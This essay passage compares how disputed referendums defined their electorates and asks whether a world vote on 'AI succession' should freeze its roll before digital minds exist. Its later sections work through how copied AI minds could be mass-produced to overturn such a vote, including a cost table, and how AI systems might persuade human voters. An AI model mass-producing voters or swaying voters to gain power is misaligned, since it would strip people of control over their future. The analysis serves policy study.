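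That draft won 11 votes on 30 October 2026, but Russia vetoed it. A Russian text that would simply have renewed the mission got three votes, as Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026) reported. The mandate ran out the following night, after 35 years in which the mission never held the referendum it was named for. The UN Secretary-General said that the mission's departure did not end the people's right to self-determination, according to allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends* (2026). Morocco's royal cabinet welcomed the departure as a step towards closing the question at the UN.

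### South Sudan and the missing vote in Abyei

South Sudan's roll relied on a much older date and weaker records, yet the referendum took place on schedule and led to independence. The civil war between northern and southern Sudan ended in 2005 with an agreement to let the south vote on secession. The voting rules, reproduced in Citizenship Rights in Africa's *Southern Sudan Referendum Act 2009* (2009), used 1 January 1956, the day Sudan became independent, as their reference date.

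People could qualify to vote in Southern Sudan's 2011 independence referendum by ancestry or by residence. To qualify by ancestry, they needed a parent from an indigenous community settled in the south by 1 January 1956, or ancestry traceable to one of the south's ethnic communities. To qualify by residence, they or a parent or grandparent must have lived in the south without interruption since that date. A trader from Khartoum who settled in Juba in 1957 therefore could not vote, nor could his grandchildren unless they qualified through another relative.

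Few people could document any of this, so the law let a chief vouch for a voter in writing or in person. The referendum commission declined to publish a list of southern communities, although an early draft constitution had named 63. Verjee thought the refusal might well be wise, because an official list could have made ethnicity the main test of citizenship in the new state and started quarrels over who belonged. But without a list, registration staff had to decide for themselves what "indigenous" meant.

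Southerners worried most about registration in the north, where the 2008 census had counted 518,271 of them. Many feared that the northern government would add people to the roll who had doubtful ties to the south and would vote for unity. The commission limited this risk by making some voters register in the south, including anyone who qualified by residence alone and people who had lost touch with their community of origin.

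The added voters could also have done damage by staying at home. The referendum was valid only if 60% of registered voters took part. If V people vote out of R on the roll, then n extra names belonging to people who never vote will bring turnout below the threshold when

n > V/0.6 − R.

If genuine turnout were 65%, extra names equal to about 8% of the roll would lower recorded turnout to 60%. If it were 90%, the extra names would have to equal 50% of the roll. The danger was serious before the vote, since turnout in seven of the ten southern states had been below 60% in the 2010 presidential election. Any turnout requirement gives people who want the vote to fail a reason to pad the roll.

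None of these problems affected the outcome. Nearly everyone who registered voted, and almost 99% of them chose independence, a margin too large for any plausible error in the roll to overturn. Sudan's government accepted the result.

Abyei, an oil-producing district on the border, was supposed to vote on the same day on whether to belong to the north or the south. The *Abyei Area Referendum Act 2009* (2009) gave the vote to the Ngok Dinka, a settled people who mostly favoured the south, and to "other Sudanese" who met a residence test. The law left that test to a commission, but the two sides could not agree on appointing it.

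The dispute was about the Misseriya, northern herders who bring their cattle into Abyei for the dry season. The northern ruling party wanted them to vote, while the southern ruling party wanted to limit the vote to permanent residents, nearly all of them Ngok Dinka. Both readings of "resident" are defensible for people who spend part of every year in a place, so the term should not have been left undefined.

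The 2008 census figures, though rough, show that either side could have won the Abyei referendum under a definition of eligible voters that it could present as reasonable. By Verjee's figures, the two districts called Abyei had 180,581 people who identified as northern and 66,778 who identified as southern. If neighbouring Twic County is included, where many displaced Ngok Dinka were living, southerners outnumber northerners by 268,322 to 181,213. The figures are rough because not everyone in Twic was Ngok Dinka, the census did not record ethnicity, and the southern party had boycotted it in part of the area.

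Anyone could also still move to Abyei and claim to live there, and the Ngok Dinka feared that the north would send settlers. Verjee suggested using the 2008 census to decide who counted as a resident, which would in effect have frozen the roll as it stood two years earlier. This would have removed the incentive to send new settlers, but it might also have locked in a northern majority. The two parties never agreed on a rule, and the official vote planned for January 2011 did not go ahead. The Ngok Dinka held their own vote in 2013 without the Misseriya, and neither government recognised it.

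### Birth and marriage in East Timor

Indonesia invaded East Timor, then a Portuguese colony, in 1975 and encouraged its own citizens to settle there. In May 1999 Indonesia and Portugal agreed that the UN would ask the East Timorese whether they accepted autonomy within Indonesia. If they refused, the territory would separate. Under the agreement (United Nations, 1999), people aged 17 or over could vote if they were born in East Timor, had a parent born there, or were married to someone who met either condition.

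The voting rule for East Timor's 1999 referendum had neither a cut-off date nor a residence test. A civil servant who came from Java in 1977 with his Javanese wife could not vote after 22 years in Dili, the capital, but his daughter, born there in 1980, could. A colleague who had married a Timorese woman could also vote, as could a Timorese exile who had not been home since the invasion. Courts blocked Guam's planned plebiscite partly because it restricted voting by ancestry, but in East Timor ancestry was only one of several ways to qualify, and some settlers qualified by marriage.

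Admitting everyone born in the territory could have defeated the purpose if Indonesia had ruled for longer. As it was, a settler's child had to be born by August 1982, less than seven years after the invasion, to be old enough to vote. The UN administration that took over after the vote used a stricter test at the border. It recognised people born in East Timor before 1975, Jerónimo explains in *Citizenship and state building in East Timor*. The civil servant's daughter would therefore not have qualified by birth alone.

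Turnout on 30 August 1999 was 98.6%, with 446,953 people voting, and 78.5% of voters rejected autonomy, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Right of Self-Determination*. Excluding settlers probably did not change the result. Reversing it would have taken about 250,000 more votes, all for autonomy, and settlers could have cast that many only if they made up more than a third of all adults in the territory.

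Pro-Indonesian militias, supported by parts of the army, then killed more than a thousand people and burned much of the territory. Indonesia's national assembly accepted the result that October, after international troops had landed. A clear voting rule signed by both governments and a very large margin did not protect the voters from people willing to use force over the result.

### Open residence in Scotland and Quebec

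The Scottish Parliament's *Scottish Independence Referendum (Franchise) Act 2013* gave the vote in the September 2014 referendum to people aged 16 or over who were on the register for local elections or a special register of young voters. British, Irish, Commonwealth and EU citizens all qualified, with no minimum period of residence. A German woman interviewed in Reuters' *Who'll be voting?* had moved to Scotland the year before and planned to vote "Yes". One in six eligible voters had been born outside Scotland.

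Most of the complaints came from people who had left Scotland. A Scot who had moved to London two years earlier told Reuters it was ridiculous that she could become a Scottish citizen through a decision she had no part in. Estimates of how many Scots were excluded for this reason range from about 800,000 in Prospect's *Scottish independence* to over a million in the Reuters report. Berry and Berry (2014), in *Scots living overseas or elsewhere in the UK*, argued that excluding them violated democratic principles.

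Their objection has some merit, because independence would have changed citizenship and border rules for people who might well have meant to return. But Scotland had no legal category of citizen that officials could use to identify them. A legal commentary from the Scottish Constitutional Futures Forum suggested letting people who were temporarily away register by declaring that they intended to come back, though it described this as cumbersome and costly. New Caledonia's law, which disregarded absences for study or work, shows that allowing for temporary absence is possible. A man from Glasgow who had spent 13 years in London and Singapore accepted his exclusion. He told Reuters that east Europeans who had settled in his home town had chosen to be there in a way that he had not.

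The nationalist Scottish government and the unionist government in London both adopted the residence rule before the vote. "No" won with 55.3%, a margin of 383,937 votes, and the nationalist leader conceded the next morning. Scots living elsewhere could hardly have changed the result. Even if 800,000 of them had voted, about 74% would have had to choose "Yes". Critics of the rule mostly suspected that nationalists had excluded them for fear they would vote "No".

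Quebec's referendum of 30 October 1995 was much closer. Élections Québec's *1995 referendum on Québec’s accession to sovereignty* records 2,362,648 votes for "No" and 2,308,360 for "Yes", a lead of 54,288 on a turnout of 93.5%. Quebec used a sliding roll with a very short wait, open to Canadian citizens who had lived in the province for six months. But immigrants could join only after the federal government, which was campaigning for "No", had made them citizens.

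Two weeks before Quebec's 1995 referendum, an MP complained in Parliament that Ottawa had sped up the processing of citizenship applications in Quebec so much that more than 15,000 new citizens would be able to vote (openparliament.ca, 1995). Another MP, Bernard Bigras, later claimed that grants of citizenship had risen from 24,000 in 1993 to 44,000 in 1995 and then fallen every year (openparliament.ca, 1999). Both MPs were attacking the government, and a rise in Quebec alone proves little without figures for the other provinces.

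Better evidence emerged thirty years after the referendum. In *Sergio Marchi confirms ‘Operation Citizenship’ happened in lead-up to Quebec referendum*, former deputy prime minister Copps (2025) described an admission by the minister responsible for citizenship at the time. Ground News' *The Scandals of the 1995 Referendum Belong to the Past*, which summarizes reporting by the newspaper *Le Devoir*, adds that Prime Minister Jean Chrétien had asked for the faster processing.

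The rise in citizenship grants almost certainly did not change who won. If there had been as many grants in 1994 as in 1995, the total for the two years would have been 40,000 higher than at the 1993 rate. If all of those additional people had been adults who voted "No", removing their votes would still have left "No" ahead by more than 14,000. Many were presumably children, and some would have become citizens before the vote anyway.

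Officials' rejection of 86,501 ballots, more than the winning margin, was also disputed. The chief electoral officer investigated three districts with abnormally high rejection rates, including Chomedey, where officials rejected 11.6% of ballots compared with 1.8% across Quebec. All three had voted heavily for "No", so any valid ballots rejected there were probably mostly votes for the winning side.

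The new citizens already lived in Quebec, and the federal government changed only how soon they could vote. A cut-off date for citizenship would have prevented this, but one for residence would not have. Any vote would have the same weakness if digital minds needed an official certificate to take part and the body issuing certificates wanted a particular result.

### Which results the losers accepted

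| Vote | Who could vote | Did both sides agree on the rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saar, 1935 | Residents on 28 June 1919 | Yes, by treaty | 90.7% for Germany, accepted |
| Western Sahara | People in the 1974 census, with additions | No | No vote |
| South Sudan, 2011 | People with family ties going back to 1956 | Yes, with details left vague | Almost 99% for independence, accepted |
| Abyei | Ngok Dinka and undefined other residents | No | No official vote |
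| East Timor, 1999 | People born there, their children and spouses | Indonesia and Portugal did | 78.5% against autonomy, accepted after mass killing |
| Scotland, 2014 | Current residents | Yes | 55.3% "No", accepted |
| Quebec, 1995 | Citizens with six months' residence | Both campaigned under it | 50.6% "No", accepted but long disputed |

Agreement on the rule has the strongest support. Every vote that took place used a rule that both main sides had signed or at least campaigned under, and the two disputes without an agreed rule produced no official vote. But agreement may partly reflect a government's willingness to lose, since governments that are not prepared to lose, like Morocco in 2003, tend to find reasons to reject the voting rules. Agreement is also not enough on its own, since New Caledonia's parties had agreed on the referendum roll and still fell out over the 2021 vote.

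Criteria that officials can check also seem to help. An address in Glasgow or a birth in Dili is easier to establish than membership of a disputed tribal grouping, and in Abyei the parties could argue indefinitely over who counted as a "resident" because the term was undefined. South Sudan is an exception, since the losing side accepted the result even though the eligibility rule there depended on chiefs' memories and an undefined idea of indigenous communities.

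The size of the majority explains that exception better than anything in the rule does. It also weakens the evidence from the Saar and East Timor, where the votes were so one-sided that even a fairly bad roll would have produced the same result. Scotland is the only case here where a substantial losing minority accepted defeat without a long dispute about who had voted. Quebec's rule was just as easy to check, but the margin there was about one percentage point, and people were still arguing about the new citizens three decades later.

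The cases give the least support to a short gap between the cut-off date and the vote. Only three of them used a fixed date, and the longest gap before an actual vote, 55 years in South Sudan, ended in an accepted result. Comparing the Saar with Western Sahara suggests that the time taken to complete the list may matter more. In the Saar, the League finished its list three years after the cut-off date and used it twelve years later. In Western Sahara, the UN was still deciding who belonged on its list a quarter of a century after the Spanish census, when one side was unwilling to lose and each new name meant another vote.

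## The case for fixing the electorate before digital minds can be created

The tribes of Western Sahara and the herders of Abyei existed long before anyone planned a referendum, and the disputes were about which of them belonged on the list. Digital minds would raise a different problem, because someone could make them in order to win a vote. The argument for a frozen roll depends on that difference and has five premises:

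1. Someone could mass-produce digital minds that reliably support one side.
2. A result obtained by making voters has no authority.
3. A cut-off date before anyone can make such minds removes the electoral gain from making them.
4. No milder rule removes it as well.
5. The digital minds left off the roll are not wronged.

### Copies that vote alike

Mass production is the easiest premise to support, because it follows from ordinary facts about software. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that anyone with enough hardware can copy a program exactly and quickly. A copied digital mind would be an adult from the start, whereas a human takes nine months to be born and, in most countries, another eighteen years to reach voting age. Even if people could afford only a few such minds at first, the number could soon grow exponentially until hardware or something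 else ran short.

Copying would also determine how the new voters voted, at least at first. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman note that copying an AI with "non-indexical" goals, which don't refer to whoever holds them, produces a population with identical motives. If a mind wants AI to take over from humanity, a thousand copies of it would all want the same outcome, whereas copies of a mind that wants to be rich would compete with each other.

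Copies of a digital mind might not agree for long. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is drafting a paper, *Strange Intelligence* (2026), on AI persons who can divide and merge. In one of his examples, an AI scientist duplicates herself. One copy keeps working at the laboratory while the other stays at home with an infant, and their memories and values drift apart. But copies made a week before a vote would have little time to drift apart.

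In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) examines how someone could rig proposed AI systems that would follow the combined values of a society. The designers must first decide who counts as a member of that society. If AI systems count, someone could dominate the outcome by mass-producing them, which might only require copying software onto new hardware. Baum also warns that, whoever made the minds, a single cyberattack could change the values of many members at once if they are identical. He suggests that this weakness might itself be a reason to exclude such minds.

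All this assumes that the law would let digital minds vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that by default they will have no legal rights. The median forecast among Caviola and Saad's respondents was that, ten years after the first digital mind, 60% of citizens would believe digital minds existed and 30% would want them to have civil rights beyond basic protection from harm. Digital minds will therefore probably not get the vote soon, but once a legislature granted it, the number of voters could rise very quickly.

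### The choice between copying and voting

*Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) described an early version of the problem, the "Copy or Vote Paradox". An AI announces that it is self-aware, and nobody can show otherwise. It claims a right to reproduce, which it can do only by copying itself, and cites a US Supreme Court decision that called procreation a basic civil right. Its copies want to count towards representation in Congress and eventually to vote. Granting all of this would overwhelm the system of government, so lawmakers would have to refuse either the copying or the vote.

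Bostrom and Shulman pose a more general form of this dilemma, a choice between regulating the creation of minds and modifying "one person, one vote". In an earlier paper, they consider what would happen if humans could make unlimited exact duplicates of themselves. People would presumably change their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". Shulman and Bostrom conclude that similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds with the same ability. This is a good answer to the charge that any such limit is prejudice against machines, though it justifies only limits that people would accept for themselves.

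A frozen roll would limit who can vote without limiting the creation of digital minds. Companies could keep making them for work or research, but no new mind would gain a vote. Regulating creation would be more intrusive, because inspectors would need to know what was running on every computer powerful enough to run a mind, including private ones. But this advantage is smaller than it looks, because Bostrom and Shulman want that kind of monitoring anyway to protect digital minds from abuse.

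### What a world vote would cost

The formula used for New Caledonia also applies to a world vote on AI succession: adding n voters reverses a result if n(2p − 1) > M, where p is the share of them who vote against the winner and M is the winner's lead. Copies of a mind committed to the losing side would all vote against the winner, so p would be 1 and n would only have to exceed M. If each copy costs c to make and run until polling day, reversing the result would cost about Mc.

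Nobody knows what c will be. Shulman and Bostrom give no figure, but they expect the hardware for a digital mind to become much cheaper than supporting a human brain and body. The table shows what happens if four billion people vote and reject AI succession, with c set at $1,000 or $10 per digital mind.

| Result among humans | Lead | Price at $1,000 a mind | Price at $10 a mind |
|---|---|---|---|
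| 51% to 49% | 80 million | $80 billion | $800 million |
| 55% to 45% | 400 million | $400 billion | $4 billion |
| 65% to 35% | 1.2 billion | $1.2 trillion | $12 billion |

If only nine in ten of the new minds voted as intended, each price would rise by a quarter. A larger lead would cost more to overturn, but only in proportion to its size, and at $10 a mind a large company could afford to overturn even a landslide. The buyer wouldn't need to know the lead in advance, because extra voters would cost little. If the other side also made voters, the result would depend on which side spent more.

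### Why a bought result would lack authority

Adding voters does not by itself spoil a vote. Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that changes a group decision in the direction the actor wants, and he counts the campaign for women's suffrage as good manipulation. The campaign changed whose values counted, but it did so by recognizing more accurately who belonged to the society. Admitting the natifs in 2026 is easy to defend in the same way.

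A simple membership rule cannot explain what is wrong with creating voters. Baum shows this with an example about killing voters. If every living adult counts, someone who kills opponents before a decision has not broken the membership rule, because the dead are no longer members. The objection to the killing has to come from the law or another part of morality. Likewise, if every existing mind counts, a million minds made last night count too, and a critic needs a further reason to dismiss their votes.

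The best reason to fix the electorate first is that votes from digital minds created later would only repeat a choice their maker had already made. People accept defeat in a referendum partly because the result depends on what millions of others decided. If one company could decide the result by renting more computers, it would depend on how much that company was willing to spend, and the losers would not have that reason to accept it.

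This reason does not apply to every new voter who exists partly for political reasons. Baum notes that Israel's fertility policy has long aimed partly at maintaining a Jewish majority, yet people born under such a policy have the same right to vote as anyone else. The difference seems to be control, since children often disagree with the people who wanted them to exist. The reason also does not apply to digital minds that a company made to keep accounts, with no thought of a vote, even if they later came to support AI succession. A frozen roll would still exclude them, as New Caledonia's excluded migrants who had come only for the wages.

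The case for freezing the electorate also applies to digital minds made to protect humanity. Shulman and Bostrom suggest keeping humans safe once digital minds outnumber them by creating a supermajority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. If those minds voted against AI succession, their votes would be as manufactured as votes for it. Defenders of a freeze would have to reject those votes too, or admit that they object to how the new minds would vote rather than to the creation of voters.

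### Waiting periods, copying limits and a closed list

With a frozen roll, someone could make a billion digital minds and gain no votes, so freezing it removes the incentive to create them for votes. It would also spare officials from deciding which machines are minds. Schwitzgebel's blog post *Debatable AI Persons* considers giving full rights to AI systems whose personhood is in doubt. People would then have to offer a path to citizenship and the vote to systems that were probably ordinary artifacts, and large numbers of them could have enormous political influence.

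A sliding roll, which would admit digital minds after a waiting period, would offer much less protection. Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who makes a million duplicates just in time to register for an election. Even with a seven-year wait, which he calls typical for immigrants seeking citizenship, the duplicates could cause political chaos after a few elections. The wait might also cost the maker very little, because digital minds could work in the meantime, and any that earned more than they cost to run would give their maker free votes. The maker could also save money by running them at a hundredth of normal speed. Measuring the wait in experienced time would make things worse, because a mind running a thousand times faster than a human would get through seven years in less than three days.

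Schwitzgebel also considers letting each AI person duplicate only once a year. That would prevent a sudden surge before an election, but a population that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years. Within seven years, someone who started with a million minds could add the 80 million votes needed to overturn a 51–49 result. Even *personhood for digital minds is good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concedes that nobody yet has the tools to stop "sybil attacks" by copied minds, in which one actor gains influence by posing as many.

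The claim that no milder rule does as well is still too strong. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a creator might have to share one vote with its copies, which would also remove the gain from copying. Ordinary law already keeps machines from voting, without any cut-off date. The main advantage of a freeze is that it should be harder to undo. A legislature could give digital minds the vote shortly before a referendum, perhaps under pressure from their owners, while a date written into a treaty or constitution would take longer to change. Even so, a freeze would not be permanent, since New Caledonia's provincial roll was widened in 2026.

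### Whether exclusion wrongs anyone

Defenders of a freeze can point out that it takes nothing away from digital minds, because none exist yet. Unlike the newcomers whom France shut out in 2007, a digital mind created in 2045 would never have expected a vote. Its makers might also not have created it if they had been required to give it political rights, so it could hardly object to lacking them.

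This last step is weak. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that if an AI were like humans in every morally relevant way, having made it would not reduce what humans owed it, and would probably increase it. Similarly, choosing to conceive a child does not give parents the right to mistreat it.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) develops the point with Emma, a fictional AI modelled closely on the human brain and owned by a company called OpenMind. Emma cannot vote, own property or make contracts of her own accord, and the company prevents her from developing political views in case they annoy its customers. The paper concludes that this plausibly wrongs her, because rational agents have a strong interest in having a say over the arrangements they live under. The company could not excuse this treatment by replying that her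 life is good on the whole and that she would not exist otherwise, because benefiting someone does not make it acceptable to wrong them.

OpenMind might instead design Emma to accept her treatment, but she could not have consented to the process that engineered her consent, because that process came before her consent. Defenders of a freeze have a further reason not to rely on such acceptance, since they hold that a vote has no authority if someone designed the voter to cast it. If so, a digital mind's agreement to go without a vote also has no authority if someone designed the mind to agree.

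So the premise that nobody is wronged is probably false, at least for digital minds as capable as Emma. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that a serious enough danger can justify excluding digital minds from a single irreversible vote, even if the exclusion wrongs some of them. Emma lacks every political right, whereas a frozen roll would deny digital minds only a vote in one referendum. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) warns that giving AI systems the political rights of adult humans could let them act against human interests, with devastating consequences, and that this danger would remain even if the systems really had welfare. It also cites work arguing that legal rights for AI systems would make people safer, so the size of the danger is in dispute.

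Bostrom and Shulman think there could be overriding practical reasons to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if those copies had the same moral status as other minds. This restriction is narrower than a cut-off date, which would also exclude a digital mind made lawfully, and only once, after that date.

### Choosing a date that nobody can exploit

Suppose a world body announced in January that any digital mind existing by December could vote on AI succession. Anyone who wanted extra votes would have eleven months to create more digital minds, and Robo-Elon would need only the last day. The announcement would encourage people to create voters, which the cut-off was supposed to prevent. The cut-off must therefore already have passed when officials announce it, as the 1994 arrival deadline for New Caledonia's referendum roll had.

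The cutoff also needs to be a calendar date. Officials could not close the roll "before the first digital mind", because people would disagree about when it appeared. If the median forecast is right, 40% of citizens will still not believe that digital minds exist ten years after the first one appears.

Some digital minds may exist already. Bostrom and Shulman argue that many popular theories are compatible with some existing AI systems having at least a little consciousness and moral status. They compared the systems they knew to small animals rather than human adults. Those systems would hardly have been plausible voters, but AI has become much more capable since. They also recommend storing enough information about the most advanced systems for people to reconstruct them later. If someone revived a stored system in 2050, improved it and asked for its vote, officials would have to decide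 whether it had existed on a cut-off date in 2026.

An earlier date would avoid most of these claims. One such date is 1 January 2020, a few months before the release of GPT-3, the language model that Bostrom and Shulman use as an example. Few people would argue that any program running that day deserved a vote.

Freezing the roll, whatever the date, would not protect the people already on it from persuasion. Each voter who changes sides shifts the margin by two votes, so winning over slightly more than 1% of those voting, or 40 million people, would overturn a 51–49 result. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that powerful AIs, or people using them, might find humans easy to persuade. That is a conjecture, but a freeze would give the losing side more reason to try, because it could still spend money on influencing existing voters but not on adding new ones. Bostrom and Shulman's proposed safeguards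 include limits on people's exposure to the most persuasive systems, and AI "guardians" that help users judge what other AIs tell them. A vote on AI succession would need similar safeguards whether or not the roll was frozen.

### When the date turns into a rule about humans

A strict cut-off of 1 January 2020 would treat humans and machines alike. Only those who existed on that day could vote, once they were old enough. The first humans it excluded would turn 18 in 2038, and by 2050 it would exclude every adult under 30.

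Holding the vote before 2038 would avoid this, just as the Saar voted before anyone born after its cut-off date was old enough to take part. The median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey put the chance that digital minds would exist by then at under 40%, so the roll might never have to exclude one. But Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many permanent choices early, and voters in the 2030s might have to decide the future of digital minds without having met any.

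If the vote came years after the cut-off date, the organisers would almost certainly admit young humans, as both of New Caledonia's restricted rolls did in different ways. The rule would then admit anyone who existed on that date and any human born since. If no digital mind existed on that date, the rule would admit all adult humans and nobody else. Moving the date back to 1990 or 1950 would make no difference. The date would exclude voters for not being human, much as Oklahoma's date of 1866 stood in for race.

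A humans-only rule is harder to defend than a date that applies to everyone. Shulman and Bostrom propose two principles against discrimination. Under the first, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. Under the second, the same is true if they differ only in how they came into existence. Neither principle guarantees anyone a vote, because beings with equal status may still need different treatment. But together they rule out the argument that a digital mind doesn't count because it is a machine or because somebody built it. The organisers would have to justify the rule by the danger of voter creation, which is a reason to exclude mass-produced minds but not obviously every digital mind.

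Officials could instead admit only the children of people already on the roll. This rule of descent would work only while nobody on the roll could have digital children. In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, two AI parents blend their initial settings to create an infant that matures slowly in their care. Other parents might choose a ready-made adolescent from a library and adjust it. An exact duplicate is at the far end of the same range, so officials who wanted to admit children but not copies would have to draw an arbitrary line.

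The hardest case for the organisers would be an upload, a person whose mind has moved from a brain to a computer. Suppose a teacher born in 1990 is on the roll. When she is dying in 2045, a company scans her brain and runs a detailed simulation of it. The simulation remembers her whole life and asks for her ballot paper. Bostrom and Shulman think the teacher could count as surviving in such a simulation, much as a patient survives a coma. If they are right, a rule based on the date should keep her on the roll, because she existed in 2020. A rule that only biological humans may vote would remove her. Organisers who wanted to remove her would have to admit that they cared about what she was made of rather than when she came into existence.

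If the teacher stayed on the roll, the company could run a thousand simulations from the same scan, each with the same memories and the same claim to her vote. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of someone is a new person or the same person running twice. If all thousand are the teacher, they all existed on the cut-off date, and the company could again create voters, this time by copying people already on the roll. The organisers could prevent this by allowing one vote for each name on the roll, however many minds claimed it. The teacher would then keep her vote after leaving her body, and nobody would gain votes by copying her. A digital mind that had never been human would still not be on the roll.

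## The case that a freeze would unjustly exclude digital minds

Suppose a company creates a digital mind in 2043 to keep its accounts. Two years later, the world votes on AI succession using a roll frozen in 2020. The digital mind is as capable as Emma, the brain-like AI in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, and it was not created to sway the vote. It may not even favour succession, since it might prefer human law to rule by a stronger AI with different aims. The freeze still excludes it, even though the result could determine whether anyone may own, copy or delete it.

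### Being affected and being bound

Political theorists call the question of who belongs in an electorate the "boundary problem". A vote can't settle it, because someone would first have to decide who could vote in it. Most answers start from one of two principles.

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius compares several versions in the collection *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022). The simplest lets every affected person take part. Another holds that each individual's influence should be "in due proportion" to how much the decision affects their interests. The bookkeeper has a strong claim under both. Bostrom and Shulman think some digital minds could have stronger morally relevant interests than humans do, so under the second version the bookkeeper might even deserve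 more influence than a human.

Under the all-subjected principle, everyone bound by a decision's rules should have a say in it. Theorists disagree about what it takes to be bound. If it means that officials can use force against you, the bookkeeper qualifies, since they could seize or delete it. If it means having legal duties, the answer depends on whether the law recognises the bookkeeper as a legal person, and at present the duties would fall on its owner. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) reports that a dozen US states have considered bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood in advance. On the second reading, such a law would also remove an AI's claim to vote. Lawmakers could exclude anyone by first denying them legal personhood, so this reading is a poor test of whether an exclusion is fair.

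*Who Should Decide* (2024) argues that neither principle works as a general rule. Someone's choice of spouse deeply affects a rejected suitor, who still has no right to vote on it, and pupils obey a teacher without helping to set the exams. On this view, who should have a vote depends on the values at stake and on what is feasible. The examples show that being affected doesn't always earn a vote, but they concern decisions that already belong to someone, such as a person's own marriage. To reject the bookkeeper's claim on the same grounds, humans would have to show that the future belongs to them in a similar way.

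### Whether a voter must feel, judge or do both

Political decisions can affect rivers, viruses and spam filters, so both principles also need a rule about what kind of thing can have a claim. In a paper on AI in Bowman's collection, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg distinguish two requirements. A "political patient" has interests that deserve political concern for its own sake. On the version they find most plausible, this requires consciousness. A "political agent" is capable of political action or judgement. On the most demanding version of the all-subjected principle, an agent must be a legal person that can follow the law and judge whether the authority behind it is legitimate.

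Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg conclude that a plausible account needs both requirements. This would exclude a machine that can suffer but cannot reason about politics, and one that reasons well but feels nothing. The bookkeeper would pass if it was conscious, it could make moral judgements about authority, and the law recognised it as a person. In 2022 they were unsure whether any AI could ever make such judgements. By July 2026 Howells-Whitaker and Lazar thought there was strong evidence that language models understand moral questions well, although the models do not consistently act on that understanding.

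Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would drop the requirement of consciousness. They start from the philosopher John Rawls's view that a citizen needs two "moral powers": a sense of justice, and the capacity to form and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. They argue that a machine could have both powers without feeling anything, and would then be entitled to "full political enfranchisement". They don't think any existing system qualifies, or that the powers would appear by accident.

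Their best argument is that a sentience requirement would set newcomers a test that existing citizens never had to pass, since nobody can prove to a determined sceptic that they are sentient. Digital minds might also give misleading answers, and the median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey expected 11.5% of digital minds to claim, systematically and falsely, that they had no subjective experience.

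This is a good objection to a sentience test, but it doesn't show that sentience is irrelevant. People need votes partly to protect themselves, and if nothing can go well or badly for a machine, it is hard to see what it loses by not voting. For doubtful cases, *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* argues that even a 1% chance that Emma has interests like a human's means her makers must justify how they treat her. That reasoning only partly applies to voting, because giving a vote to a machine without interests dilutes the votes of everyone who has interests.

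Lebrun, in *The Artificial Voter*, asks instead whether AI should vote because it might decide better than people, for instance by handling more information or representing future generations. Better judgment would be an odd basis for the bookkeeper's claim, since no human on the roll has to prove theirs.

People may keep disagreeing for a long time about which machines are conscious. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026) recommends continuing public deliberation, which might still help them find some common ground. A freeze is compatible with that, because a digital mind without a vote could take part in the debate beforehand, but it would have to persuade an electorate that included no digital minds.

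### How much a mind's origin should count

Bostrom and Shulman's principle that origin alone does not change moral status supports the bookkeeper's case more directly. On this principle, the bookkeeper's interests should not count for less than a human accountant's just because a company built it. Bostrom and Shulman propose the principle mainly to stop digital minds from becoming an abused caste.

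The principle still allows unequal treatment. A doctor who can save only one of two patients might choose the younger, who would benefit more, without thinking that the older one matters less. Bostrom and Shulman's exception for illegally mass-produced copies also has a practical basis, because limiting the copies' political power would reduce the incentive to make them and soften the consequences if someone did.

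The exception may seem unfair to the copies, which broke no law themselves, but withholding their votes is closer to confiscating the proceeds of a crime, because those votes are what their maker wanted. It differs in this way from the old restrictions on inheritance by children born outside marriage, which many countries imposed partly to discourage the parents and most have since given up as unjust. The bookkeeper's maker broke no law and gained no vote, so anyone who wants to exclude the bookkeeper needs a different reason.

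### Four differences between a settler and a created mind

The bookkeeper's case differs in several ways from that of the nurse from Lyon, though a defender of the freeze might equate them because New Caledonia's frozen rolls also excluded people who had done nothing wrong. Not all of the differences support giving the bookkeeper a vote.

A French nurse excluded from an independence referendum can still vote for her president and mayor, and she could move back to Lyon. A digital bookkeeper excluded from a vote on AI succession might have no other vote, and it couldn't move away from the result, which would affect the whole world. Other rights could soften the exclusion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that digital people might be given rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans who injure them, but warns that some rights could make an AI takeover easier.

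Having nowhere else to go isn't enough to earn a vote. *Who Should Decide* says that its author, an Italian citizen living in Britain in 2016, felt more aggrieved about having no vote in the Brexit referendum than in that year's American presidential election, though the American result mattered more and nobody could escape it. The chapter gives two reasons for this. Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, and they had moved there on terms that the referendum might cancel. The bookkeeper can't complain of broken terms, because nobody promised it anything. Including it would also be harder, since officials would need a rule for counting copies.

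The best argument that a freeze would be unjust is probably that the bookkeeper did not choose to exist, whereas the nurse chose to move. In 1983 Kanak independence leaders were willing to vote alongside "victims of history", people who were in New Caledonia through no fault of their own. Every digital mind likewise exists through no fault of its own, including one that somebody made to win a vote. The description also fits the natifs, people born in New Caledonia, who gained the provincial vote in 2026 after a long exclusion.

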